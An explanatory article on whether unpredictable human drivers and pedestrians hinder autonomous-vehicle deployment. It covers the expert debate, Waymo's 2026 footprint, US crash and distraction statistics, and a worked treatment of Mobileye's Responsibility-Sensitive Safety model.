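# Autonomous vehicles and the unpredictability of human road users as a barrier to mainstream deployment

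## Driverless cars among human drivers: the claim and its two readings

In an autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, computers steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. Google began testing such cars in 2009, and engineers, journalists and officials have since attributed their slow spread to costly sensors, bad weather and wary regulators, among other causes. Another explanation is the behavior of other people on the road. Drivers speed, read their phones, drive drunk and roll through stop signs, and pedestrians cross where they should not. On this view, coping with such behavior is the hard part of driverless driving, and the cars will stay rare until somebody solves that problem.

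The claim that unpredictable human road users hold back driverless cars can be read in two ways, depending on who has to change. On one reading, engineers must build cars that cope with erratic people. On the other, governments must restrain erratic people, or keep them out of the cars' way, before driverless cars can become common. Writers on the subject often slide from one reading to the other, although the remedies have little in common.

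### Level 4 and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human as a fallback. A Level 5 vehicle could drive wherever a competent human could. Driverless operation means that no human driver is in the vehicle, though passengers may be.

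The operational design domain is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions for which engineers have designed the system. It can be small. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis, and its Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October 2026, according to Waymo (2026). A company can leave out a district where it finds the traffic too difficult. A Level 4 service that works well is therefore good evidence about its own domain but weaker evidence about the streets beyond it.

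### How the software handles other people

In *Humans Remain a Threat to Automated Driving*, the industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid (2018) wrote that driving software recognises, anticipates and then decides, and pointed out that human drivers follow the same order. One example is a car waiting at a green light to turn left across the oncoming lane, in a country that drives on the right.

The first stage is perception, in which software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to list the position, speed and heading of each nearby road user. A road user is anyone on or beside the road. Suppose the list contains a van 120 metres away, approaching at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), and a pedestrian standing at the corner of the side street.

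In the next step, trajectory prediction, the software estimates the paths each road user may take over the following few seconds and gives each path a probability. It might give the van a 90 per cent chance of carrying on at the same speed, an 8 per cent chance of slowing to turn off and a 2 per cent chance of speeding up to beat the lights. It might give the pedestrian an 85 per cent chance of staying put and a 15 per cent chance of stepping out.

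The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, has to act on those numbers. If the turn takes five seconds, a van at a steady 15 metres a second arrives after eight, which leaves a margin of three seconds. A van averaging 22 metres a second (about 49 mph) arrives after five and a half, which leaves half a second. The planner can't rule out every turn with some unlikely bad outcome, because the car would then never turn, but it can't disregard unlikely paths either, because a fleet makes the same turn many thousands of times and will eventually meet one. The car's own movements also affect the behaviour it is trying to predict. The van driver may brake on seeing it start to turn, and the pedestrian may step out because it has waited.

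Abuelsamid thought the middle stage was the hardest. Signs do not move, and a heavy vehicle's weight limits how sharply it can swerve, but a pedestrian at the kerb or a cyclist can change direction almost instantly.

### Five kinds of human conduct

The word "unpredictable" covers several kinds of conduct, which make different demands on this software.

An honest error is a mistake by a sober, attentive person who means to obey the rules. For example, a van driver may leave the indicator on after a corner, so the van appears about to turn but continues straight. A driverless car has to treat a signal as evidence of what will happen, and keep some margin in case it is wrong.

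Distraction is harder to spot because nothing looks wrong until the driver fails to react. A van can hold its lane and speed perfectly while its driver reads a message. The planner therefore cannot assume that other drivers will brake. A car can slow early and smoothly, but once it has stopped, it can do little else about the driver behind it. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project at the time, wrote in July 2015 that distracted drivers were hitting its cars "surprisingly often". Jalopnik's *Google Driverless Car Crashes Are Your Damn Fault, Puny Humans* repeated the complaint more bluntly.

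Drivers impaired by drink, drugs or fatigue react slowly and steer erratically. They may drift over the centre line or drive on the wrong side of the road, though weaving gives some warning. Prediction software must allow some probability for movements that unimpaired drivers almost never make, and that recordings of ordinary traffic therefore seldom contain.

When drivers break rules deliberately, they often do so in regular ways that software can learn. Krisher (2017), in *What's holding back self-driving cars?*, a story for the Associated Press, collected American examples. Drivers routinely exceed the limit by 10 to 15 mph. In the "California stop" they roll through a stop sign when nothing is coming, and in the "Pittsburgh left" they let one oncoming car turn across them as the light goes green. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University allowed for the Pittsburgh left by making their cars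 wait a second or more after the light changes. It is more awkward to decide whether the car itself should break rules, for example by crossing a double yellow line to pass a cyclist. In Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015), the researcher Brandon Schoettle asked, "how much do you let them break the law?"

Deliberate exploitation means taking advantage of a car's caution. Krisher reported isolated cases of drivers pulling out in front of Teslas and similar cars, knowing that the cars would brake automatically. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described pedestrians who, for fun, stepped in front of Waymo's cars, moved away and stepped back again. Better prediction helps little here, because the car must stop even if the software forecasts the next step into the road with complete confidence. Any remedy has to change what people gain by stepping out.

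### From "less idiotic" drivers to "weird" behaviour

Google's own staff made this claim early. In Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015), a monthly note from what was still Google's project, the team described people who changed their minds, ran red lights and made up their own rules, and concluded that the cars needed to be ready for them. That September, Richtel and Dougherty (2015) covered the subject in the New York Times in *Google’s Driverless Cars Run into Problem*. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's head of software, said in the article that human drivers needed to be "less idiotic". The story, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, described a Google car that could not get through a four-way stop in 2009 because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely while they kept edging forward. Donald Norman, who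 directed a design laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, blamed the cars, saying "The real problem is that the cars are too safe."

Dolgov blamed human drivers, but Google's engineers changed how the car drove. They programmed it to inch forward at four-way stops, and Fortune (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they were also getting it to cut corners and pause less often, as human drivers do.

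In the same year, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman argued in *Driving in the Networked Age* that people act unpredictably around driverless cars because they have little experience of them. He thought the obvious solution was to minimise mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the same roads. He suggested that cities could start with driverless-only streets or downtowns, and predicted that the public would eventually demand a ban on human driving in most places. He quoted Elon Musk's suggestion that March that people might outlaw driving as too dangerous, and Musk's follow-up that Tesla favoured letting people drive.

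Krisher made the claim in the headline of a May 2017 story, answering the headline's question with "Human drivers". The experts in the story expected robotaxis in limited areas within three to five years. They thought it would take many years for driverless cars to share most side streets, boulevards and freeways with human drivers, because programmers first had to work out human behaviour and local habits. John Hanson of Toyota said, "It's hard to program in human stupidity", and also mentioned people who try to game the technology.

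The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a more careful argument that January in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*. He began with the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where pedestrians and drivers use glances and gestures to settle who goes first. A driverless car cannot return a glance. If it pushes on regardless, residents will resent it for acting as if it had priority over them, and if it always yields, it will get stuck at busy crossings, infuriate the drivers behind it and invite teasing. Brooks expected public contempt, followed by tight limits on where the cars could go. They would be allowed first in garages and other places without pedestrians, and later for ride-hailing in parts of cities where people keep to the walk signals. In this argument, people follow unwritten rules and are not especially erratic. The difficulty is that a machine cannot take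 part in these exchanges. The title of the version he published in IEEE Spectrum that August, *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, is blunter than his reasoning supports.

The dispute over who should change became public in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with an interest in the start-up Drive.AI, told The Verge that developers should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". Brooks quoted the passage in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and replied that if governments could change everyone's conduct by asking, they could end drunk driving today and save those lives without any new cars. In replies to readers' comments, he nonetheless granted that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades.

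Ng repeated his advice to the Los Angeles Times that August, citing as precedents that people have learned to keep off railway tracks and take care around school buses. The historian Peter Norton gave the paper a less flattering precedent: jaywalking became an offence in most of the United States only because car makers lobbied for it in the 1920s. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said that if safety requires complete separation from people, trains already provide it. Uber and Waymo said they aimed to build cars for the world as it is.

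Urmson's often-repeated remark dates from that November, when he was running the self-driving company Aurora. *Hunkering down for the AV race* (Axios, 2018) reports his view that the hardest part of the remaining work is understanding humans and predicting their "weird" behaviour. Only "weird" is in quotation marks; the rest is the reporter's paraphrase. Three weeks later, Abuelsamid printed the whole phrase as Urmson's own words.

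By 2026 the complaint had broadened beyond badly behaved people. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that keep meeting unexpected situations for which they have no script. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) chose the rate of human intervention as the measure to watch, arguing that it will determine profit. His leading example was a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars blocked junctions because the traffic lights were out, not because anyone was driving erratically.

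### What each reading predicts

Both readings start from the observation that human road users are unpredictable, so counting bad drivers cannot show which is correct. They differ on what to expect as the software improves while human behavior stays the same.

| Evidence | If the cars must learn to cope | If people must change first |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of services | Grows on ordinary streets as the software improves | Stalls at the edge of orderly or separated districts |
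| Crash rates | Keep falling, even for crashes that other people start | Reach a floor that other people's conduct sets |
| Better trajectory prediction | Makes driving safer and less hesitant | Helps little, because the worst conduct leaves no time to respond |
| Exploitation of cautious cars | Fades with familiarity, or with firmer driving | Grows as people learn that the cars always yield |
| Separate lanes, bans, stricter enforcement | Useful but not necessary | Necessary before any wide deployment |

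The answer could depend on the type of behaviour. Engineers may well teach a car to expect the Pittsburgh left but still have no way to handle someone who steps in front of it for amusement. It is also possible that money, regulation or the supply of human support staff limits the fleets more than road users' behaviour does, in which case neither reading identifies the main obstacle.

### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

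Waymo has by far the largest service in the United States. Counts of its cities vary with the date and the method. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 cities a day later. By 20 October, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the figures at 15 areas and 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo does not publish its fleet by city, so the vehicle numbers and areas below are Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger relayed in September. The mileage comes from Waymo.

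| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) | Driverless miles to end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 860 | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | 67.1 million |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | 92.1 million |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | 8.6 million |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | not in the total |
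| Nashville | over 100 | 155 | not in the total |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 | not in the total |

The five mileage figures add up to Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which excludes miles in the newer cities. Over those 271.3 million miles, the company reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark.

Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. In January 2026 Brooks ranked Amazon's Zoox a very distant second and did not accept that Tesla's service was operational in the same sense. General Motors disbanded Cruise, the early leader, in December 2024. Companies including Baidu and Pony AI also carry passengers in driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, and in August 2026 The Star reported that Uber and Pony AI planned to put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. Waymo is preparing to enter ten countries, including Japan, Germany and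 England.

Waymo's cars share streets with drivers and pedestrians who have not been retrained or separated from them. This rules out the strictest form of the second reading, that no driverless service could run until people changed, but it is not mainstream deployment. Hoffman's essay cites Musk's estimate of more than two billion conventional cars in the world, or about 500,000 for every car in Waymo's fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the target for the end of 2027 at 20,000.

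## Records of human driving: how common distraction, impairment and rule-breaking are

Autonomous vehicles must allow for drunk, distracted and speeding drivers, but will encounter some of these often and others rarely. American records of how common they are differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Police officers have to work out what happened after a crash, while cameras inside cars film the seconds before it. Roadside observers and phone sensors cover ordinary driving, nearly all of which ends without incident.

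### What police reports capture

In 2024, 39,254 people died in crashes on American roads, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's figures for alcohol and speeding come from the same report, and its figures for distraction come from *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026).

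| Conduct | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths | What puts a crash in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 11,904 | 30% | A driver or motorcyclist had at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood |
| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% | Police charged a driver with a speeding offence, or noted racing, breaking the limit or going too fast for conditions |
| Distraction | 3,208 | 8% | The police report identified a driver as distracted |

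The shares cannot be added up because the categories overlap, as when a drunk driver is also speeding. Each share includes every death in a crash in that category, whether or not the drunk or speeding driver was at fault.

The evidence is firmest for alcohol, because a laboratory can measure it. When a driver has no test result, NHTSA estimates one statistically. NHTSA has also compared drivers who crashed with drivers who did not, and estimated that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 is about four times as likely to crash as one with no alcohol. The speeding figure depends more on the officer's judgement, particularly when a driver was within the limit but driving too fast for a wet road.

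Distraction leaves little measurable evidence. The surviving driver may be the only witness, and has good reason not to mention a phone. If the driver died, there may be nobody to ask. Some police report forms have no box for distraction. In those cases NHTSA relies on the officer's written account of the crash, and if that doesn't mention distraction either, the driver isn't counted as distracted. Some errors inflate the count, because it includes drivers who were looking at something outside the car, which may have been a street sign. But *Distracted driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, concludes that police data "almost certainly underestimate" the role of distraction in fatal crashes.

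The undercount may be large. A separate NHTSA study of the cost of crashes used in-car video to measure the distraction rate and estimated 10,546 distraction-related deaths in 2019, over three times the 3,154 counted from police reports for 2020. The estimate's weakness is its assumption that distraction plays much the same part in fatal crashes as in the milder ones that cameras mostly record. Drowsiness is just as hard to detect after a crash. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, cites an estimate that 17.6 per cent of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver. Researchers produced that estimate by applying a model built from detailed crash investigations to the national file of fatal crashes.

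Distracted drivers also endanger themselves. Of the 3,208 people who died in distraction crashes in 2024, 1,713 were in the distracted driver's own vehicle. Another 639 were pedestrians, cyclists or others outside a vehicle. The remaining 856 were in other vehicles, a group that would include a robotaxi's passengers.

### Cameras inside ordinary cars

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' own cars and let them drive as usual. The largest in the United States was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that the study followed about 3,400 drivers around six sites between 2010 and 2013, with the largest sites in Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, and the road ahead and behind,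 while other instruments logged speed, braking and acceleration.

Software searched 5.5 million trip files for signs of trouble, such as braking harder than 0.65 g or a sudden swerve. Staff at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute then watched the video to remove false alarms. They confirmed 1,549 crashes, under a broad definition that included clipping a kerb.

*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analysed 905 of these crashes, leaving out the low-risk tyre strikes. The researchers compared the crashes with 19,732 clips of ordinary driving, which the institute had picked at random in proportion to the time each volunteer spent moving faster than 5 mph. For each crash and clip, coders noted whether the driver was doing anything besides driving over about six seconds, and looked for driving errors, such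 as speeding or failing to yield, over about 20 seconds.

Drivers were distracted, meaning they were doing something besides driving, in 51.9 per cent of the ordinary clips and 68.3 per cent of the crashes. According to Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, the driver was distracted in 618 crashes and not in 287, odds of 2.15 to 1. In the ordinary clips, the counts were 10,247 and 9,485, odds of 1.08 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 2, and because crashes are rare, this means distraction roughly doubled the risk of a crash.

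The 51.9 per cent figure for distraction includes adjusting the radio, eating and dealing with passengers. The whole six-second window counts as distracted even if the task took two seconds, so the true share of driving time is somewhat lower. Drivers were using a handheld phone in 6.4 per cent of clips and showed visible signs of impairment, which includes drowsiness as well as drink and drugs, in 1.9 per cent.

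The risk varied greatly with what the driver was doing. The speeding row below comes from Young's account of the study, and the other rows come from a table that NHTSA reproduces.

| Conduct | Share of ordinary clips | Odds ratio for a crash (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding, over the limit or too fast for conditions | 2.8% | 12.8 (10.1–16.2) |
| Dialling a handheld phone | 0.1% | 12.2 (5.6–26.4) |
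| Reaching for an object other than a phone | 1.1% | 9.1 (6.5–12.6) |
| Looking at an object outside the car | 0.9% | 7.1 (4.8–10.4) |
| Texting | 1.9% | 6.1 (4.5–8.2) |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 3.2% | 2.2 (1.6–3.1) |
| Adjusting the radio | 2.2% | 1.9 (1.2–3.0) |

Visible anger, sadness or agitation raised the risk nearly tenfold, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

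These ratios are probably too high for everyday driving, because the comparison group was "model driving" by people who were alert, attentive and sober. Dingus acknowledged in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* that this choice raises the ratios. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, a later AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis of the same recordings, compared 566 crashes with 1,749 ordinary moments when the same drivers were travelling in similar weather, at a similar hour and speed. In that comparison, texting roughly doubled the odds of a crash, with a ratio of 2.2 against 6.1 in the original study.

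Young, a driving-safety consultant, objected that the speeding category combined breaking the speed limit with driving within it but too fast for the conditions. After separating the two and removing clips with other errors, distractions or impairments, he got ratios of 5.4 and 71.5 respectively. Hindsight partly explains the higher ratio, since a coder who has just watched a car slide off a bend will naturally call its speed unsafe. The distinction still matters for a driverless car, because its radar can measure how far an oncoming van is over the limit but not whether the van's tyres will grip on a wet bend.

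### Roadside counts and phone sensors

SHRP 2 finished filming in 2013, and phone habits have changed since. NHTSA also posts observers at the roadside in daylight to record what passing drivers are doing. The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that these observers saw 2.2 per cent of drivers handling a device in 2015 and 4.5 per cent in 2024.

Phone sensors give a lower figure. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted driving fell 8.6% in 2024* reported that drivers handled their phones for 1 minute 22 seconds per hour of driving, or about 2.3 per cent of the time. That was 22 per cent below the 2022 peak. Drivers who know that an app is scoring them may behave better than others, and the company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells phone-based driver monitoring. Both trends can be right, since phone use could have risen for years and then fallen.

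### How many such drivers a fleet would meet

Even a small percentage of distracted or impaired drivers adds up to many encounters over a fleet's mileage. Suppose that, for each mile a robotaxi drives in a city, ten human-driven vehicles come close enough for a mistake by their drivers to matter. That makes ten million encounters over a million miles. If 4.5 per cent of those drivers are handling a device, the fleet encounters 450,000 of them, or one every 2.2 miles. With the phone-sensor figure of 2.3 per cent, the total is about 230,000. If 1.9 per cent are visibly impaired, as in the SHRP 2 clips, the fleet encounters 190,000 impaired drivers.

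The figure of ten vehicles per mile is an assumption, and the results are proportional to it. Three per mile on quiet streets would give 135,000 drivers handling devices, and thirty per mile in dense traffic would give 1.35 million. The calculation also assumes that local drivers resemble the national sample and that the daytime share holds at night. The night-time assumption is wrong for drink-driving, because a robotaxi that collects people from bars at closing time will meet far more drunk drivers than one on the morning commute.

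Almost all these encounters end without a crash. NHTSA's 2024 totals of 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 3.29 trillion miles driven give about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Even if a driver with a phone had caused every one of them, far more than 99.99 per cent of the 450,000 encounters would have passed without a reported crash. Usually the driver looks up in time, or nothing happens that needs a response.

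Distracted drivers are therefore part of normal traffic for a fleet of any size. A planner that braked hard for each one would be braking every couple of miles, so the software has to identify the few who are about to do something dangerous. Even if stricter enforcement halved phone use, a vehicle would still encounter one distracted driver every four or five miles.

### Where the 94 per cent figure comes from

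Promoters of driverless cars have often cited a figure from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, which suggests that automation could prevent nearly all of them. Mueller (2022) reports in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that the survey covered 5,471 police-reported crashes between 2005 and 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationally. It included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an ambulance crew and left at least one vehicle needing a tow. It therefore missed crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk drivers make up an unusually large share of traffic.

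Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", the immediate reason for the last event in the chain that led to it. In 94 per cent of crashes, this was a driver's error. But they gave each crash only one critical reason, however many things contributed.

Mueller gives the example of a woman driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill round a bend in the rain. The car slid on standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread left, so investigators coded the tyres as the critical reason. They also listed the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions as associated factors. This crash falls outside the 94 per cent, although the driver's speed contributed to it. Crashes inside the 94 per cent may likewise have involved bald tyres or a badly designed junction.

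The figure therefore counts how often a driver made the last mistake. It cannot show how many crashes would be avoided if a computer drove one of the cars, since the computer may make its own mistakes and the other driver can still make theirs. It is also weak evidence that other people are unpredictable, because many crashes, like the Camry's, don't involve anyone else's behaviour.

### How many crashes automation might prevent

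IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* to examine which human errors automation would remove. They sorted the drivers' contributions to each crash into five groups. "Sensing and perceiving" covered failures to notice a hazard, including through distraction. "Predicting" covered misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed or what someone would do next. "Planning and deciding" included speeding, illegal manoeuvres and following too closely. "Execution" covered poor control of the car, such as swerving the wrong way. "Incapacitation" covered alcohol, drugs, illness and sleep.

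They then assumed that driverless cars would see better than people and could not be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same choices as human drivers. On that assumption, automation would prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that involved only sensing and perceiving errors, and the 10 per cent that involved incapacitation. The other 67 per cent could remain. Planning and deciding errors contributed to 41 per cent of all crashes, execution errors to 23 per cent and predicting errors to 17 per cent. Those shares add up to more than 67 per cent because some crashes involved more than one kind of error.

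The industry objected the day the study came out. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, said the study's own data implied that the cars would prevent 72 per cent of crashes if they were not assumed to speed and break the law. Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crashes* (2020) reported that the companies also said they were programming their cars to avoid more complex mistakes, such as a botched evasive manoeuvre.

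IIHS and PAVE disagreed less than the headlines suggested. IIHS's estimate applied only if self-driving cars drove too much like people, and in IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), Mueller advised putting safety ahead of riders' preferences. If designers follow that advice and their cars obey the law, a figure near PAVE's is reasonable, though some of the speeding crashes also involved errors that obeying the limit would not fix. The worry about humanlike driving was still fair, because Google had already been teaching its cars to cut corners and pause less.

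A more basic limit of both estimates is that they assume every vehicle on the road drives itself. In mixed traffic, automation replaces drunk drivers only in the cars it controls, and other drunk drivers remain on the road. Automation would then prevent fewer crashes than estimated, unless driverless cars avoid enough crashes caused by other people's mistakes to make up the difference. IIHS could test that more directly in 2026, when it compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers.

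## Theory: how much room a car must leave for other people's mistakes

A robotaxi in a city may meet a distracted driver every couple of miles, so its designers have to decide how much misconduct the planner should allow for. A car that allowed for everything other people could physically do would barely move. A pedestrian standing a metre from its path could, at an ordinary walking pace, be in front of it in about 0.7 seconds. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), close to the limit on a dry road. To be certain of missing her, it would have to be doing no more than about 3 metres a second, or 7 mph, and it would have to slow down this much for everyone waiting to cross.

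If the planner instead assumed that everyone obeyed the law, the car would keep up with traffic but could crash when somebody ran a red light. Real driving falls between these two policies. Engineers have tried to define the right balance with mathematics, and lawmakers with phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable".

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known mathematical answer came from Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with a car in the middle of a motorway with other vehicles on every side. The car cannot stop the others from driving into it, and forbidding it from getting into that position would mean "staying in the parking lot". They therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash and leaves enough room for other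 people's reasonable mistakes, rather than promising zero crashes.

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model puts into formulas the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

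The Mobileye researchers wanted a formal model partly because they doubted that miles driven could prove a car safe. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or about 30 million miles at 30 mph, and argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1 per cent of that. But the thousandfold target is the researchers' own assumption, and a fleet needs far fewer miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

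### The following distance, worked through

The first rule is the easiest to turn into a formula. One car follows another in the same lane, and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap between them is:

d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
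- t: the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car guarantees once it has responded
- b_max: the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, on the pessimistic assumption that it was speeding up. The third term is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping.

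Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The terms come to 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, which gives a gap of about 40 metres. If b_max, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front, is lowered to 6 m/s² and nothing else changes, the last term grows to 33.3 and the gap shrinks by about 8 metres, to 32.

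The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from those starting values. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry if every driver kept the gap and every car were 4.5 metres long.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40 m | 1,600 |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,970 |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65 m | 1,030 |
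| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond, as a person might | 73 m | 920 |
| The rear car guarantees braking of 6 m/s² | 22 m | 2,720 |

A busy motorway lane carries around 2,000 cars an hour, and the most defensive assumption about the car in front would roughly halve that. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors made the same point about an unlimited b_max, which would force the car to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The last two rows show that a machine's quick reactions and dependable brakes can shorten the gap without any change in how other people drive.

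A wrong assumption about the front car does not always lead to a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps the 32-metre gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² after all. If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 8 metres a second (18 mph). Braking at 4.7 m/s² would have avoided the collision, and most cars can brake much harder than that on a dry road.

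### What the proof covers

Two more definitions turn the formula into a driving rule. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the formula allows. The proper response is for the rear car to keep its acceleration within the limit a during the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof works forward through time. The car starts at a safe distance, and it cannot hit anything without first entering a dangerous situation. When it enters one, the gap is exactly the minimum, so the proper response is enough to prevent a collision. The situation then becomes safe again, or the car stops and remains stopped until it can safely start. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation on the trip.

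The car can run this check against each neighbour separately and obey the tightest limit, so the computing required grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof for cars in the same lane. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving software that runs partly on computers outside the car, where network delays lengthen the response time. With the starting values above, each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the gap.

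A computer can check the logic of such a proof, but not whether real drivers stay within b_max. The proof also assumes that the car's sensors have detected the vehicle in front and measured its speed correctly.

### Blame, drunk drivers and hard braking

A model based on responsibility might let the car have a crash it could have avoided, as long as someone else was to blame. Mobileye's fifth rule addresses this by requiring the car to avoid such a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) likewise states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It describes a related method that calculates everywhere other road users could go in the next second or two, leaving out moves for which they alone would be responsible.

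The fifth rule answers the objection in principle, but the proof gives no guarantee once other people exceed the assumed limits. RSS also does not require a driver to speed up when someone approaches too fast from behind. The Mobileye researchers left that duty out on purpose because it could conflict with the duty to brake for a vehicle in front, and the car could then no longer check its neighbours one at a time. The choice was mathematically sensible, but it means RSS barely addresses the inattentive drivers who kept hitting Google's cars in 2015.

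Assigning blame also gives little guidance for ordinary driving, in which a car constantly shifts small risks between people. For instance, moving left to give a cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans such situations and asked them how the car should drive. The driving they preferred differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. RSS leaves room for such preferences because it only rules out dangerous moves and lets the planner choose among the rest, so the planner's designers still have to decide how to share the risk.

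Drunk drivers pose a harder problem, most clearly when they drive on the wrong side of the road. When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS defines the safe distance as the room both need to stop, assuming that the driver on the wrong side brakes harder. Suppose each car is doing 15 metres a second (34 mph), with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car on the correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 80 metres. If the drunk driver never brakes, no distance is long enough, because the drunk driver's car will hit the driverless car even after it has stopped, unless one of them leaves the lane.

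Mobileye's side has a reply to this too, in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which points to the fifth rule as the safeguard when other road users go beyond the reasonable assumptions. In the wrong-way case, the car would swerve if it had clear space. A sober human could do no more, but the swerve might not prevent a crash. Most impaired drivers stay within the assumed limits most of the time. Hardly any of the visibly impaired drivers in the SHRP 2 clips of ordinary driving can have been on the wrong side of the road.

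The proper response may also reduce comfort and fuel efficiency, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic. Hard braking also surprises the driver behind. Designers can reduce these problems by having the ordinary planner keep more than the minimum gap, so that the car rarely needs the emergency response. But other drivers are more likely to cut into a larger gap, and each one who does shrinks it again.

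### Who decides what is foreseeable

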